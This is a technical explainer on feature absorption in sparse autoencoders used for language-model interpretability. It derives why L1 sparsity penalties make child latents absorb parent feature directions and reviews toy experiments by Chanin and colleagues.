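# Why sparsity penalties make sparse autoencoders absorb hierarchical features

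## Sparse autoencoders and features that imply one another

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It is meant to break that activity into parts that a person can recognise, such as one for French text and another for words that start with S. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that looks inside trained networks to work out how they compute their outputs. Feature absorption is a recurring fault in which a part that appears to track a general concept is inactive on some examples of that concept, and a part for something more specific represents the concept instead. The cause is the term in the autoencoder's training loss that keeps most parts inactive at any one time.

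### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called an activation. Trying to interpret an activation one number, or neuron, at a time tends to fail. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

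Researchers therefore usually assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, which may run across many neurons. A feature is a concept represented this way. The activation is then the sum of the directions of all the features present on the input, each multiplied by the feature's strength. On the token "short", the sum would include a direction for "starts with S", one for the word itself, and some others. Some researchers doubt the assumption that concepts correspond to single directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses representations of days, months and years that lie on a circle in two dimensions, which no single direction captures, though it adds that researchers dispute how to interpret them. The argument about absorption depends only on the simple case of one direction per feature,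 which the experimenter makes true in a toy model by choosing the directions.

An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, yet networks appear to represent many more than n concepts. This is called superposition. Because the features outnumber the dimensions, their directions overlap somewhat. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both present with strength 1, the reading along the first direction is 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference from the second.

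The surplus is large in a plane but can be very small in a high-dimensional space, because the number of directions that fit within any fixed limit on their overlap grows exponentially with the dimension. Even random directions overlap little. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on synthetic data, notes that their typical overlap shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension, which comes to roughly 0.02 in 2,500 dimensions. Small overlaps would still add up if thousands of features were present together, but the interference stays tolerable because only a few features are present on any given input.

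### The autoencoder and its loss

The autoencoder has to recover the directions, and their strengths on each input, from the activations alone. A method that returns at most n components cannot give each feature its own component when there are more than n features, so the autoencoder has a hidden layer wider than the activation it reads. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 hidden units on a layer of 512 neurons. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and the number of latents is the autoencoder's width. Some of the earlier literature also calls latents "features", but the two terms need to stay separate here because the question is whether a given latent matches a feature of the network.

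Two equations describe the standard design. The first encodes and the second decodes:

z = ReLU(Ex + b₁)

x̂ = Dz + b₂

Here x is the activation, z is the list of latent activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each row of the matrix E is the encoder direction of one latent. The autoencoder measures how far x points along that direction and adds a constant from b₁. If the result is positive, the latent fires with that strength. Each column of the matrix D is the decoder direction of one latent. The autoencoder multiplies this direction by the latent's activation and adds the result to the reconstruction. It also adds the constant vector b₂ to every reconstruction.

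E and D are separate sets of weights, and training can make them differ. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were further apart, which reduced confusion between them. Absorption relies on this difference between encoder and decoder weights, which lets a latent fire under conditions that don't match what it contributes to the reconstruction.

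Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity cost of z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second grows with the activity of the latents, and the sparsity coefficient λ determines how much reconstruction error can rise for a given reduction in activity without increasing the loss. Activity is commonly measured by L0, the number of latents that fire on an input, or L1, the sum of their activations. If five latents have activations 0, 2, 0, 0.5 and 0, then L0 is 2 and L1 is 2.5.

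L0, the number of active latents, measures sparsity more directly than L1, but it changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. The original recipe therefore penalises L1. However, L1 also falls when the same latents fire more weakly, so training can shrink activations even when this adds some reconstruction error.

The L1 penalty can also be reduced without making the activations sparser. If a latent's decoder direction becomes ten times longer and its activation ten times smaller, the latent adds the same vector to the reconstruction, but its contribution to the penalty falls by nine tenths. Repeating this rescaling enough times across all latents would bring the penalty close to zero without turning any of them off. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one, so that a latent's activation equals the length of the vector it contributes.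 Others leave the lengths free and multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the two versions have the same best solutions, up to rescaling.

A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty. On each input it keeps the k latents with the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses L0 directly and there is no λ to tune. Simple and complicated inputs therefore get the same number of latents. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per input across a batch, so individual inputs can use more or fewer.

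### When one feature implies another

Absorption depends mostly on which features occur together. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) says that two features form a hierarchy if one is present whenever the other is. The implied, more general feature is the parent and the other is the child. Every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" is a child of "dog". The word "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". The spelling example is convenient because nobody can dispute the implication, and a researcher can tell whether the parent feature should be present by looking at the word.

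Two features can be present or absent in four combinations. The table below gives the probability of each combination when the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the rates that Chanin and colleagues use in their main toy experiment. In one column the features are independent, and in the other the child implies the parent.

| Probability | Features present | Example | If independent | If child implies parent |
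|---|---|---|---|---|
| p11 | both (a joint input) | "short" | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| p10 | parent alone | "snake" | 0.2375 | 0.20 |
| p01 | child alone | none | 0.0375 | 0 |
| p00 | neither | "table" | 0.7125 | 0.75 |

Each feature is equally common in both columns. The columns differ in how the features occur together, most importantly in the third row, because a strict hierarchy requires p01 = 0. Implication is a stronger condition than correlation, since two features can occur together far more often than chance even if the child sometimes appears without the parent. Implication can also hold in only one direction. In the last column, the parent is present whenever the child is, but the child is present on only a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent.

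### Absorption and feature splitting

An autoencoder might have one latent whose decoder direction is "starts with S" and another that fires on the word "short". On "snake", only the first fires. On "short", both features are present, and the autoencoder can reconstruct the activation in two ways. In the separate code, both latents fire and each adds its own direction. In the merged code, the "short" latent's decoder direction also contains "starts with S", so that latent reconstructs both features by itself. Both codes can reconstruct the activation equally well, but the merged code uses one latent instead of two.

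For the merged code to work, the "starts with S" latent must not fire on "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain the S direction twice. A negative "short" component in the latent's encoder direction is enough to prevent this, because it cancels the positive contribution from the initial letter and the ReLU returns zero. The latent's decoder direction is still cleanly "starts with S", but the latent now fires on words that start with S except "short".

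This is called feature absorption, because the child latent has absorbed the parent direction. Chanin and colleagues found this pair of latents in an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The gap is hard to see when interpreting the autoencoder. People commonly label a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and for the parent latent they would find a list of words starting with S. The label would fit every word on the list, so nothing would reveal that the latent fails to fire on a word missing from it. If the concept were deception, a monitor built on the latent would miss cases without any sign of doing so.

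Absorption resembles feature splitting, a more benign effect described earlier, in which several specific latents replace a general one as the autoencoder gets wider or sparser. Bricken and colleagues, who first described splitting, tracked the latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. An autoencoder with 512 latents had one for base64 strings. With 4,096 latents there were three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. With 16,384 there were many more. Chanin and colleagues report that in one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, "starts with L" had split into a latent for lowercase l and a latent for uppercase L. They checked this with a simple classifier that had to detect the initial letter from a limited number of latents. Adding a second latent markedly improved the classifier's score for L but made little difference for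 N, as one would expect if a single latent was already nearly enough to detect N.

The two L latents each follow a rule that a person can state, and together they cover the general concept, so someone who wants "starts with L" can use both. An absorbed parent latent, however, has exceptions that its label gives no reason to expect. To find them, one has to know which of many thousands of other latents have absorbed part of the concept, and those latents appear to represent something else.

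It is less clear how much absorption differs from splitting. Chanin and colleagues class absorption as a harmful variety of splitting, and Dorrell gives a mathematical reason for grouping the two. In an idealised version of the autoencoder's training problem, without the restrictions of a particular encoder, no optimal solution contains a latent that fires only when another latent fires. This rules out a faithful pair of latents for "dog" and "labrador", since the "labrador" latent would fire only when the "dog" latent did. Splitting avoids such pairs by giving each breed a latent and dropping the general one, while absorption keeps a "dog" latent that fires only for dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. On this view the mechanism is much the same in both cases, and absorption is worse because the remaining "dog" latent is easily mistaken for one that covers all dogs.

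### Where the idea came from

The suspicion that the sparsity penalty distorts what an autoencoder finds dates back to the first reports of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues were surprised to see separate latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics, because one latent for the word and one for each subject would have seemed more natural. They acknowledged that the L1 penalty might be pushing too far towards sparsity, but thought the network probably did represent such specific combinations to some extent, because these allow sharper predictions of the next word.

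In a February 2024 blog post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Demian Till imagines a network with two common features, which sometimes occur together, and a third that is rare. An autoencoder with three latents could give one to each feature. It could also use one latent for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the two together, so that no input containing only the common features needs more than one active latent. The rare feature then goes unrepresented, but if it is rare enough and λ is high enough, the reduction in the sparsity penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. In Till's view, adding latents may not solve this, because they may represent further combinations, and lowering λ gives up the sparsity that made the latents readable. Splitting would then be partly an artefact of the training loss. Three weeks later another post,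 *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), studied the question in small experiments.

Chanin and colleagues named absorption in September 2024 in *A is for Absorption*, later an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. Their case differs from Till's in whether merging features requires an extra latent, which affects how often one should expect the problem. Till's combination latent takes a place that another feature could have used, because the autoencoder still needs a latent for each of the two common features on its own. In a strict hierarchy, the child never occurs without the parent, so two latents, one for the parent alone and one for the parent and child together, cover every input that contains either feature. Representing the parent and child separately also takes two latents. Chanin and colleagues prove that in this setting,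 for a simple family of encoder and decoder weights, the loss falls steadily as the child latent takes over more of the parent direction.

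## Comparing the cost of the separate code and the merged code

The proof by Chanin and colleagues takes a few lines of algebra. It gradually changes the separate code into the merged code and tracks the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty. In the published version, one decoder direction grows longer as absorption proceeds, which exaggerates how much the penalty falls. Once this is corrected, the calculation predicts how strongly each latent should fire in a trained autoencoder, which a small experiment can check.

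### A path between the two codes

Let the perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ be the directions of the parent and child features. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The autoencoder has no constant terms b₁ and b₂. The parent latent has activation z₁ and the child latent z₂. Other latents represent any other features and do not respond to these two. Chanin and colleagues give the two latents the following weights, where δ is the absorption degree.

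| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

The code is separate at δ = 0, where each latent reads and writes its own feature, and merged at δ = 1, where the child latent writes both features. The term −δf₂ in the parent latent's encoder lowers that latent's activation when the child feature is present. Till's post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* already pointed out that a combination latent needs inhibitory weights of this kind elsewhere in the encoder. If the latents for the single features still fired alongside it, the combination latent would not reduce the sparsity penalty.

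A strict hierarchy permits three kinds of input, and the activations follow from f₁·f₁ = f₂·f₂ = 1 and f₁·f₂ = 0.

| Input | z₁ | z₂ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone, f₁ | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| Joint input, f₁ + f₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a joint input, the parent latent supplies 1 − δ of the parent direction and the child latent's decoder supplies the remaining δ, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1. The path ends at δ = 1 because beyond it the ReLU would hold z₁ at zero while the child latent added too much of the parent direction. If the child appeared without the parent, the child latent would still add δf₁, for a squared error of δ², but that input never occurs in a strict hierarchy.

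The activations sum to 2 − δ on a joint input, to 1 when the parent is alone, and to 0 otherwise. Weighting by how often each input occurs gives

expected L1 = p11(2 − δ) + p10

With the rates used earlier, p11 = 0.05 and p10 = 0.20, this falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The reconstruction error stays at zero throughout, so the loss falls by λ · p11 for each unit of δ. The merged code therefore has a lower loss than the separate code for any positive λ.

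The same comparison explains why the child latent absorbs the parent direction and not the reverse. Suppose the parent latent's decoder took on δ of the child direction so that the child latent could fire less on joint inputs. The parent latent also fires on the 20% of inputs that contain the parent alone, and each of those reconstructions would include δ of the absent child's direction, giving a squared error of δ². The child latent can carry the parent direction without this kind of error because it never fires when the parent is absent.

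### Correcting for the length of the decoder direction

The child latent's decoder direction, f₂ + δf₁, has length √(1 + δ²), which rises from 1 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. This lengthening lowers L1 by itself. For example, stretching the direction by a factor of 1.41 at δ = 0, where neither latent has absorbed anything, cuts L1 on a joint input from 2 to 1.71. The published formula includes this effect in the saving from absorption, even though the usual training methods prevent it.

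Chanin and colleagues do not separate the two effects, so the corrected calculation here is not theirs. Divide the child latent's decoder direction by √(1 + δ²) and multiply its encoder direction by the same amount. The latent adds the same vector to the reconstruction as before, which remains exact, but its activation on a joint input is now √(1 + δ²). The L1 cost of a joint input becomes

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

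This equals 2 at δ = 0 and √2 at δ = 1. Its slope is −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²), which is always negative because the fraction is below one. It therefore still falls along the whole path, but more slowly as δ grows, with the slope going from −1 to −0.29. Expected L1 falls from 0.300 to 0.271, a reduction of 0.029, compared with 0.050 under the published formula. About two fifths of the published reduction came from the longer decoder direction.

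The proof's conclusion still holds after the correction, but the child latent's expected activation in a trained autoencoder changes. In the published version, the child latent has activation 1 on joint inputs for every δ. With decoder directions of length one, its activation on those inputs rises from 1 to 1.41 as it absorbs the parent.

### Other strengths and overlapping directions

The parent and child directions form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, each of length 1, and their sum is the long side, of length √2. When decoder directions have length 1, a latent's activation is the length of the vector it contributes, so the separate code has an L1 norm of 2 and the merged code has an L1 norm of √2. Dorrell makes the same point about autoencoders with spare latents. If two latents with different decoder directions fire on an input, a single latent pointing at that input could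 reconstruct it equally well with a smaller L1 norm.

If the parent has strength a and the child strength b, the sparsity penalty on a joint input is a + b for the separate code and √(a² + b²) for the merged code. The difference is always between 0.59 and 1 times the smaller strength, and is proportionally smallest when the strengths are equal. If the parent has strength 1 and the child 5, the penalty is 6 for the separate code and 5.10 for the merged one, so merging removes 0.90 of the 1 that the parent latent would have added.

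A strong child also makes absorption harder to notice in the weights. The cosine similarity between the merged decoder direction and the parent direction is a/√(a² + b²). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When the child is five times as strong as the parent, the similarity is only about 0.20, so the decoder direction looks almost purely like the child. The latent still supplies the full parent component on joint inputs because it fires so strongly. All of this assumes that the ratio of a to b is the same on every joint input. If the ratio varies, no single decoder direction fits every input, and absorption can remain partial.

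The merged code also has a lower sparsity penalty than the separate code when the features are not perpendicular, unless they have the same direction. If the cosine similarity between f₁ and f₂ is c, the merged code's penalty is √(a² + b² + 2abc). For strengths of 1, this is 1.34 when c = −0.1, 1.48 when c = 0.1 and 1.73 when c = 0.5, compared with 2 for the separate code. The two penalties are equal only when c = 1, which means parent and child have the same direction. The encoder has to change, because f₂ would now pick up some of the parent. As long as no feature's direction is a combination of the others, one encoder direction responds only to the parent and another only to the child. Replacing f₁ and f₂ with these directions in the encoder gives a path with exact reconstruction at every δ. Under superposition, such directions do not exist for every feature, and the autoencoder has to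 use its constant terms and the ReLU to keep interference down.

The triangle argument applies even without a hierarchy, because any two features that occur together incur a smaller sparsity penalty as one latent than as two. In the main experiment of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, there are two sets of two features, and every input contains one feature from each set. Four latents can represent either the four individual features, with two latents active on every input, or the four possible combinations, with one active. The autoencoders mostly learned the combinations. With a hierarchy, merging is also guaranteed to need no extra latent and cause no reconstruction error, even though the parent sometimes appears without the child.

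### L1 falls gradually and L0 all at once

If the penalty instead counts active latents, it is 2 on joint inputs for any δ below 1, because the parent latent still fires, however weakly. It drops to 1 only when δ reaches 1. The table uses unit-length decoder directions and the same rates as before.

| δ | L1 on a joint input | Expected L1 | L0 on a joint input | Expected L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
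| 0 | 2.00 | 0.300 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 1.78 | 0.289 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.281 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.275 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.271 | 1 | 0.25 |

Both penalties are lowest at full absorption. The L1 loss falls all the way there from the separate code, with about two thirds of the reduction in the first half of the path. The L0 loss is flat until the last point, so an autoencoder with δ = 0.9 has the same L0 loss as one with no absorption. A method that follows the slope of the L0 loss would therefore have no reason to start merging. Methods that limit L0 in practice do not simply follow the slope of the count, so this comparison does not show how they behave.

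Under L0, a completed merger saves exactly one latent per joint input, regardless of the parent's strength or the angle between the features. Under L1, the saving shrinks with the weaker feature's strength, so merging a faint parent into its child saves little.

Under either penalty, merging lowers the loss for any positive λ, because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out a case with an L0 penalty where merging does reduce accuracy. In its model, each child's direction is the sum of a shared parent direction and a part of its own with length α. If k children are present, one latent per child reconstructs the activation exactly, at a penalty of λk. A single latent for the parent direction reduces the penalty to λ but loses the children's own parts, which adds a squared error of α²k. The single latent has the lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k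 − 1). With α = 1, this threshold is 2 for two children and 1.25 for five.

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption too, although the parent latent replaces the child latents. They distinguish it from the gaps in a latent's firing that Chanin and colleagues describe. The latents they assign to individual children already contain the parent direction, as the child latent does in the merged code. Their threshold therefore marks when it becomes worthwhile to give up detail about the children. It does not determine whether a child latent will take over the parent direction, which happens without any loss of detail under a strict hierarchy with fixed strengths.

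### From a cheaper code to a trained autoencoder

The proof compares members of one family of weights. Chanin and colleagues state that optimisation favors a higher δ provided that the autoencoder learns weights of this form or has no others available. This shows that the separate code is not stable under an L1 penalty, since training could always lower the loss by increasing δ, but it does not show where training ends up. Some quite different set of weights might have an even lower loss, or training might stop before it reaches the set with the lowest loss.

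For two features alone, a short argument that Chanin and colleagues do not give shows that no code can reconstruct the inputs exactly with a lower L1 penalty than the fully merged code. When decoder directions have length one, the activations must sum to at least the length of the reconstruction, by the triangle inequality. The sum is therefore at least 1 for the parent alone and at least √2 for a joint input, and the fully merged code meets both limits exactly. It is still optimal when some reconstruction error is allowed. With the loss used here and λ below 2, the best possible response to an input of length r is a single latent pointing straight at it with activation r − λ/2. The merged code can produce this response on both kinds of input if each latent also has an encoder bias of −λ/2. Full absorption thus minimizes the loss over all encoder and decoder weights, provided that b₂ stays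 at zero as in the proof. Dorrell's more general condition also excludes the separate code, in which the child latent fires only when the parent latent does.

Training may not find the minimum, but the shrinkage of λ/2 suggests how it could start moving towards it. In the separate code, the L1 penalty makes both latents fire slightly too weakly, so the reconstruction of a joint input falls short by λ/2 along each of the parent and child directions. If the child latent's decoder turns slightly towards the parent direction, it fills part of the parent's shortfall on joint inputs. Other inputs are unaffected because the child latent doesn't fire on them. The parent latent can then fire a little less on joint inputs, which reopens the shortfall and makes it worthwhile for the decoder to turn further. Repeated many times, these small changes move δ from 0 to 1.

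Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a related result from the same shortfall. They study a feature that occupies a plane or a larger subspace, with inputs spread evenly over all its directions. The autoencoder already has perpendicular latents that can reconstruct all of these inputs. If it gains a latent whose decoder direction lies midway between two of the existing ones, the new latent can make up for both shortfalls at once on inputs where both of those latents fire. Each small unit of its activation lowers the reconstruction term by about 1.41λ and raises the penalty by only λ. The loss therefore falls, even though the new latent does not expand what the autoencoder can represent.

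Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem assumes that every input gets its ideal activations, which a real encoder may not be able to produce, and it covers only L1 penalties. It also involves adding a latent, which is closer to feature splitting than to absorption. Still, it shows that the L1 penalty favors merged directions even when the features have no hierarchy. When they do have one, the autoencoder can get the benefit of a merged direction by rotating a latent it already has.

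Training may not reach the lowest possible loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the loss surface of autoencoders and related models contains many partial minima. These are points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss, even if a better solution exists elsewhere. They find that hierarchies among concepts produce absorption patterns that are partial minima, which would help to explain why an autoencoder stays in an absorbed state once it reaches one. However, they analyse an approximate loss for very rare features, in which each feature occurs by itself. That loss also has no separate penalty term, so the result does not carry over directly to joint inputs under an L1 penalty.

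Zhang and colleagues found that training does not always follow a cost comparison. When they computed the costs of their two codes sample by sample, the switch between the codes came within about 5% of the predicted λ in all 30 settings. When they trained TopK autoencoders in 16 settings, the switch came within one step of the predicted latent budget in only 12. In the other four, the autoencoders kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts, a mixture that the formula does not consider. A cost comparison can rank only the codes included in it, so the two-feature prediction also needs to be tested by experiment.

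### Training an autoencoder on four features

Chanin and colleagues ran that experiment with four features, whose directions were random and perpendicular to each other in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature had strength 1 when present. One was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The autoencoder had four latents, enough for one per feature. They trained it on 100 million inputs, using an L1 penalty with λ = 0.00003 and a learning rate of 0.0003.

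The task is deliberately easy. The feature directions don't overlap, the autoencoder has enough latents, and the separate code would reconstruct every input exactly. If the autoencoder still fails to give each feature its own latent, superposition and a shortage of latents can't be the cause.

In the baseline run, all four features occur independently. The autoencoder recovers them perfectly, with one latent per feature and matching encoder and decoder directions. The most common feature still sometimes occurs with each of the others, and merging them would lower L1 on those inputs. But a feature that occurs on 5% of inputs appears without the common one on 3.75% of all inputs, and on those a merged decoder direction would add the common feature even though it is absent.

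Chanin and colleagues then let one of the 5% features occur only when the 25% feature is present, which makes the 5% feature the child and the 25% feature the parent. They keep the child's overall rate at 5% and change nothing else, so any difference from the baseline must come from how the two features occur together.

Two grids show the results, one for the encoder and one for the decoder. Each row is a latent, each column is a true feature, and each cell gives the cosine similarity between them. With perfect recovery, every latent has a similarity of 1 with one feature and 0 with the rest, and the two grids look alike. The weights in the proof imply a different pattern for full absorption, which the next table shows for the parent and child alone.

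| Weights | Separate code: similarity to parent, child | Full absorption: similarity to parent, child |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent, encoder | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Child latent, encoder | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Parent latent, decoder | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Child latent, decoder | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |

The parent latent's encoder gains a negative child component, and the child latent's decoder gains a parent component. The parent's decoder and the child's encoder don't change. For features of equal strength, δ is the child decoder's similarity to the parent feature divided by its similarity to the child feature. The encoder is a less exact measure of absorption because the parent latent is inactive on joint inputs whether its encoder direction is f₁ − f₂ or f₁ − 2f₂. The negative entry can therefore be larger than the table predicts without any further absorption.

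The trained autoencoder shows this pattern, and its parent latent does not fire on joint inputs. The two features outside the hierarchy each keep a clean latent, as in the baseline, so only the pair whose co-occurrence changed is affected.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an October 2024 blog post on the same experiment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), lists the activations on some sample inputs. When only the parent feature is present, the parent latent has activation 0.99 and the others are at zero. When parent and child are both present, only the child latent fires, with activation 1.42. Under the separate code, both latents would fire with activation 1 in this second case. The published formula at δ = 1 predicts that the parent latent is at zero and the child latent is at 1. The version with decoder directions of length one also puts the parent latent at zero, but it puts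 the child latent at 1.414, within half a percent of the observed value.

Someone who read the child latent's activation as the strength of the child feature would therefore overestimate it by about 40%. The feature's true strength is 1 on every joint input, but the activation is 0.42 higher because the latent now contributes the longer vector that contains both features.

With λ = 0.00003 and an expected L1 saving of 0.029, full absorption lowers the loss by less than a millionth, whereas failing to reconstruct the child at all would raise it by 0.05. Absorption can still develop because the reconstruction error is the same at both ends of the path, so nothing offsets the small reduction in the penalty. In this model, lowering λ further should therefore weaken the tendency towards absorption but not reverse it.

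Readers can repeat the experiment without specialised hardware. Chanin and colleagues used SAELens, an open-source library for sparse autoencoders. Its documentation page *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data* describes tools for building inputs from known features and measuring how well an autoencoder recovers them. According to the page, small models train on an ordinary processor in under a minute.

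### Ten features in nine dimensions

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* includes a second experiment that tests absorption under superposition, with ten features in nine dimensions. The feature directions start random, and an optimisation step then makes them as close to perpendicular as possible. Every pair still has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or −0.1. That is close to the theoretical minimum, because ten directions in nine dimensions cannot all have overlaps smaller than one ninth. It is also several times the typical overlap in a high-dimensional space, so the test is harsher in this respect than a test on a large language model would be.

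The parent is again present on 25% of inputs and the nine other features on 5% each. One of the nine, the child, occurs only alongside the parent. For overlaps of one ninth, the triangle calculation predicts that the merged code's sparsity penalty on a joint input is 1.49 if parent and child point slightly towards each other, and 1.33 if they point slightly apart. The separate code's penalty is 2 either way. Overlap of this size changes the reduction in penalty somewhat but preserves most of it, so absorption should still appear.

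The parent latent's encoder has the same gap for the child, and the child latent's decoder mixes the two features. The parent latent's encoder also counteracts interference from the eight features outside the hierarchy. Because the feature directions overlap, each of those features would otherwise shift the latent's reading up or down by about a tenth whenever it occurred, which could make the latent fire when it should be inactive.

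Besides having overlapping directions, this run uses a penalty coefficient of 0.03, a thousand times higher than in the four-feature run, because training with more features in superposition seemed to require it. The experiment therefore shows that absorption still occurs with overlapping directions at this stronger penalty, but doesn't test whether the weaker one would have been enough. The post also repeats both experiments with the encoder and decoder forced to share their weights, which rules out the asymmetry that the merged code relies on, and absorption disappears in both.

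## When feature strengths vary: partial and full absorption

In the toy experiments so far, every feature had strength 1 whenever it was present. Chanin and colleagues consider this unrealistic because a language model's features probably vary in strength across inputs. If the parent's strength varies, the hierarchy is still strict, but the merged code can no longer reconstruct every joint input exactly. In their experiment, the autoencoder then learns a code between the separate and merged ones.

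### A merged latent fixes the ratio of parent to child

A merged latent has one activation for both features, so its parent and child parts can only grow or shrink together. In discussing their first results, Chanin and colleagues described a "snake" latent that is 80% "snake" and 20% "starts with S". Suppose a model activation contains 75 units of "snake" and 25 of "starts with S". If the latent fires strongly enough to supply the 75 units of "snake", it supplies only 18.75 of "starts with S". The parent latent can fire weakly to add the other 6.25.

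If the activation instead contains 85 units of "snake" and 15 of "starts with S", the "snake" latent supplies 21.25 units of "starts with S", which is 6.25 too many. The parent latent can't subtract the excess, because the ReLU prevents negative activations. The "snake" latent could fire less, but then it would supply too little "snake". The autoencoder can therefore correct a shortfall in the parent direction with some extra activity, but an excess leads to reconstruction error.

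Only variation in the ratio causes this problem. If parent and child both double in strength, the merged latent can double its activation and still reconstruct the input exactly. *SynthSAEBench* partly links the two strengths in its standard data by multiplying each child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's mean, on the reasoning that "golden retriever" should be stronger when "dog" is. This removes the parent's own variation from the ratio but leaves the child's, which typically has a standard deviation a little over a tenth of its mean.

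### An experiment with a varying parent

Chanin and colleagues repeated their four-feature experiment but varied the parent's strength around a mean of 1, with a spread of 0.1. The child and the two unrelated features stayed at 1. The table compares the activations they list for some sample inputs with the predictions of the earlier formulas. The predictions use an absorption degree of δ = 0.78, chosen here to fit the results. If the parent has strength a, the parent latent should fire at a − δ on joint inputs, or not at all if a is below δ. The child latent should fire at √(1 + δ²).

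| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent: observed | Parent latent: predicted | Child latent: observed | Child latent: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.27 |

A single value of δ reproduces all the activations to within 0.01. The child latent supplies 0.78 of the parent direction on every joint input, whatever the parent's strength, and the parent latent adds any remainder. At a parent strength of 0.75, the child latent supplies 0.03 too much and the parent latent does not activate.

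Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. In full absorption, the parent latent does not fire on inputs that contain both features, and the child latent supplies the whole parent direction. In partial absorption, the child latent supplies part of that direction, and the parent latent fires weakly or only on some of these inputs. Partial absorption can also occur when feature strengths are fixed, if the child feature sometimes appears without the parent feature.

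Partial absorption removes most of the L1 penalty that full absorption would. When both features have strength 1, the two activations sum to 1.49, compared with 2 for the separate code and 1.41 for the fully merged code. The correction also constrains the encoder more tightly. The parent latent has to fire at a − δ on most joint inputs, so the negative child component in its encoder can no longer be larger than necessary.

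### What sets the absorption degree under an L1 penalty

Chanin and colleagues explain why the parent latent fires weakly but do not calculate the value at which δ settles. The following derivation is not from published work. It assumes that the child latent has the same activation on every joint input, which is nearly true in the table, and at first ignores the small shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

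Write (y)₊ for y when y is positive and zero otherwise. If the child has strength 1 and the parent strength a, the average loss on joint inputs is

average of (δ − a)₊² + λ · [average of (a − δ)₊ + √(1 + δ²)]

The first term is the squared error on inputs where the child latent supplies too much of the parent direction. The bracket contains the activations of the parent latent and the child latent. Raising δ increases the error but usually reduces the sum of the activations. The two effects balance when

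2 · average of (δ − a)₊ = λ · [P(a > δ) − δ/√(1 + δ²)]

where P(a > δ) is the share of joint inputs on which the parent is stronger than δ. On those inputs, each unit of δ reduces the parent latent's activation by one unit. The last term is the accompanying rise in the child latent's activation, which is always less than one unit.

If the parent's strength hardly varies, the left side stays close to zero until δ nears the mean strength of 1, so little offsets the saving and δ rises almost to 1. If the strength varies more, the parent is unusually weak on some inputs, and the error on those inputs keeps δ lower. A larger λ gives the saving more weight, which raises δ. The table gives the solutions for normally distributed strengths with a mean of 1.

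| λ | Standard deviation 0.01 | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.97 | 0.65 | about 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

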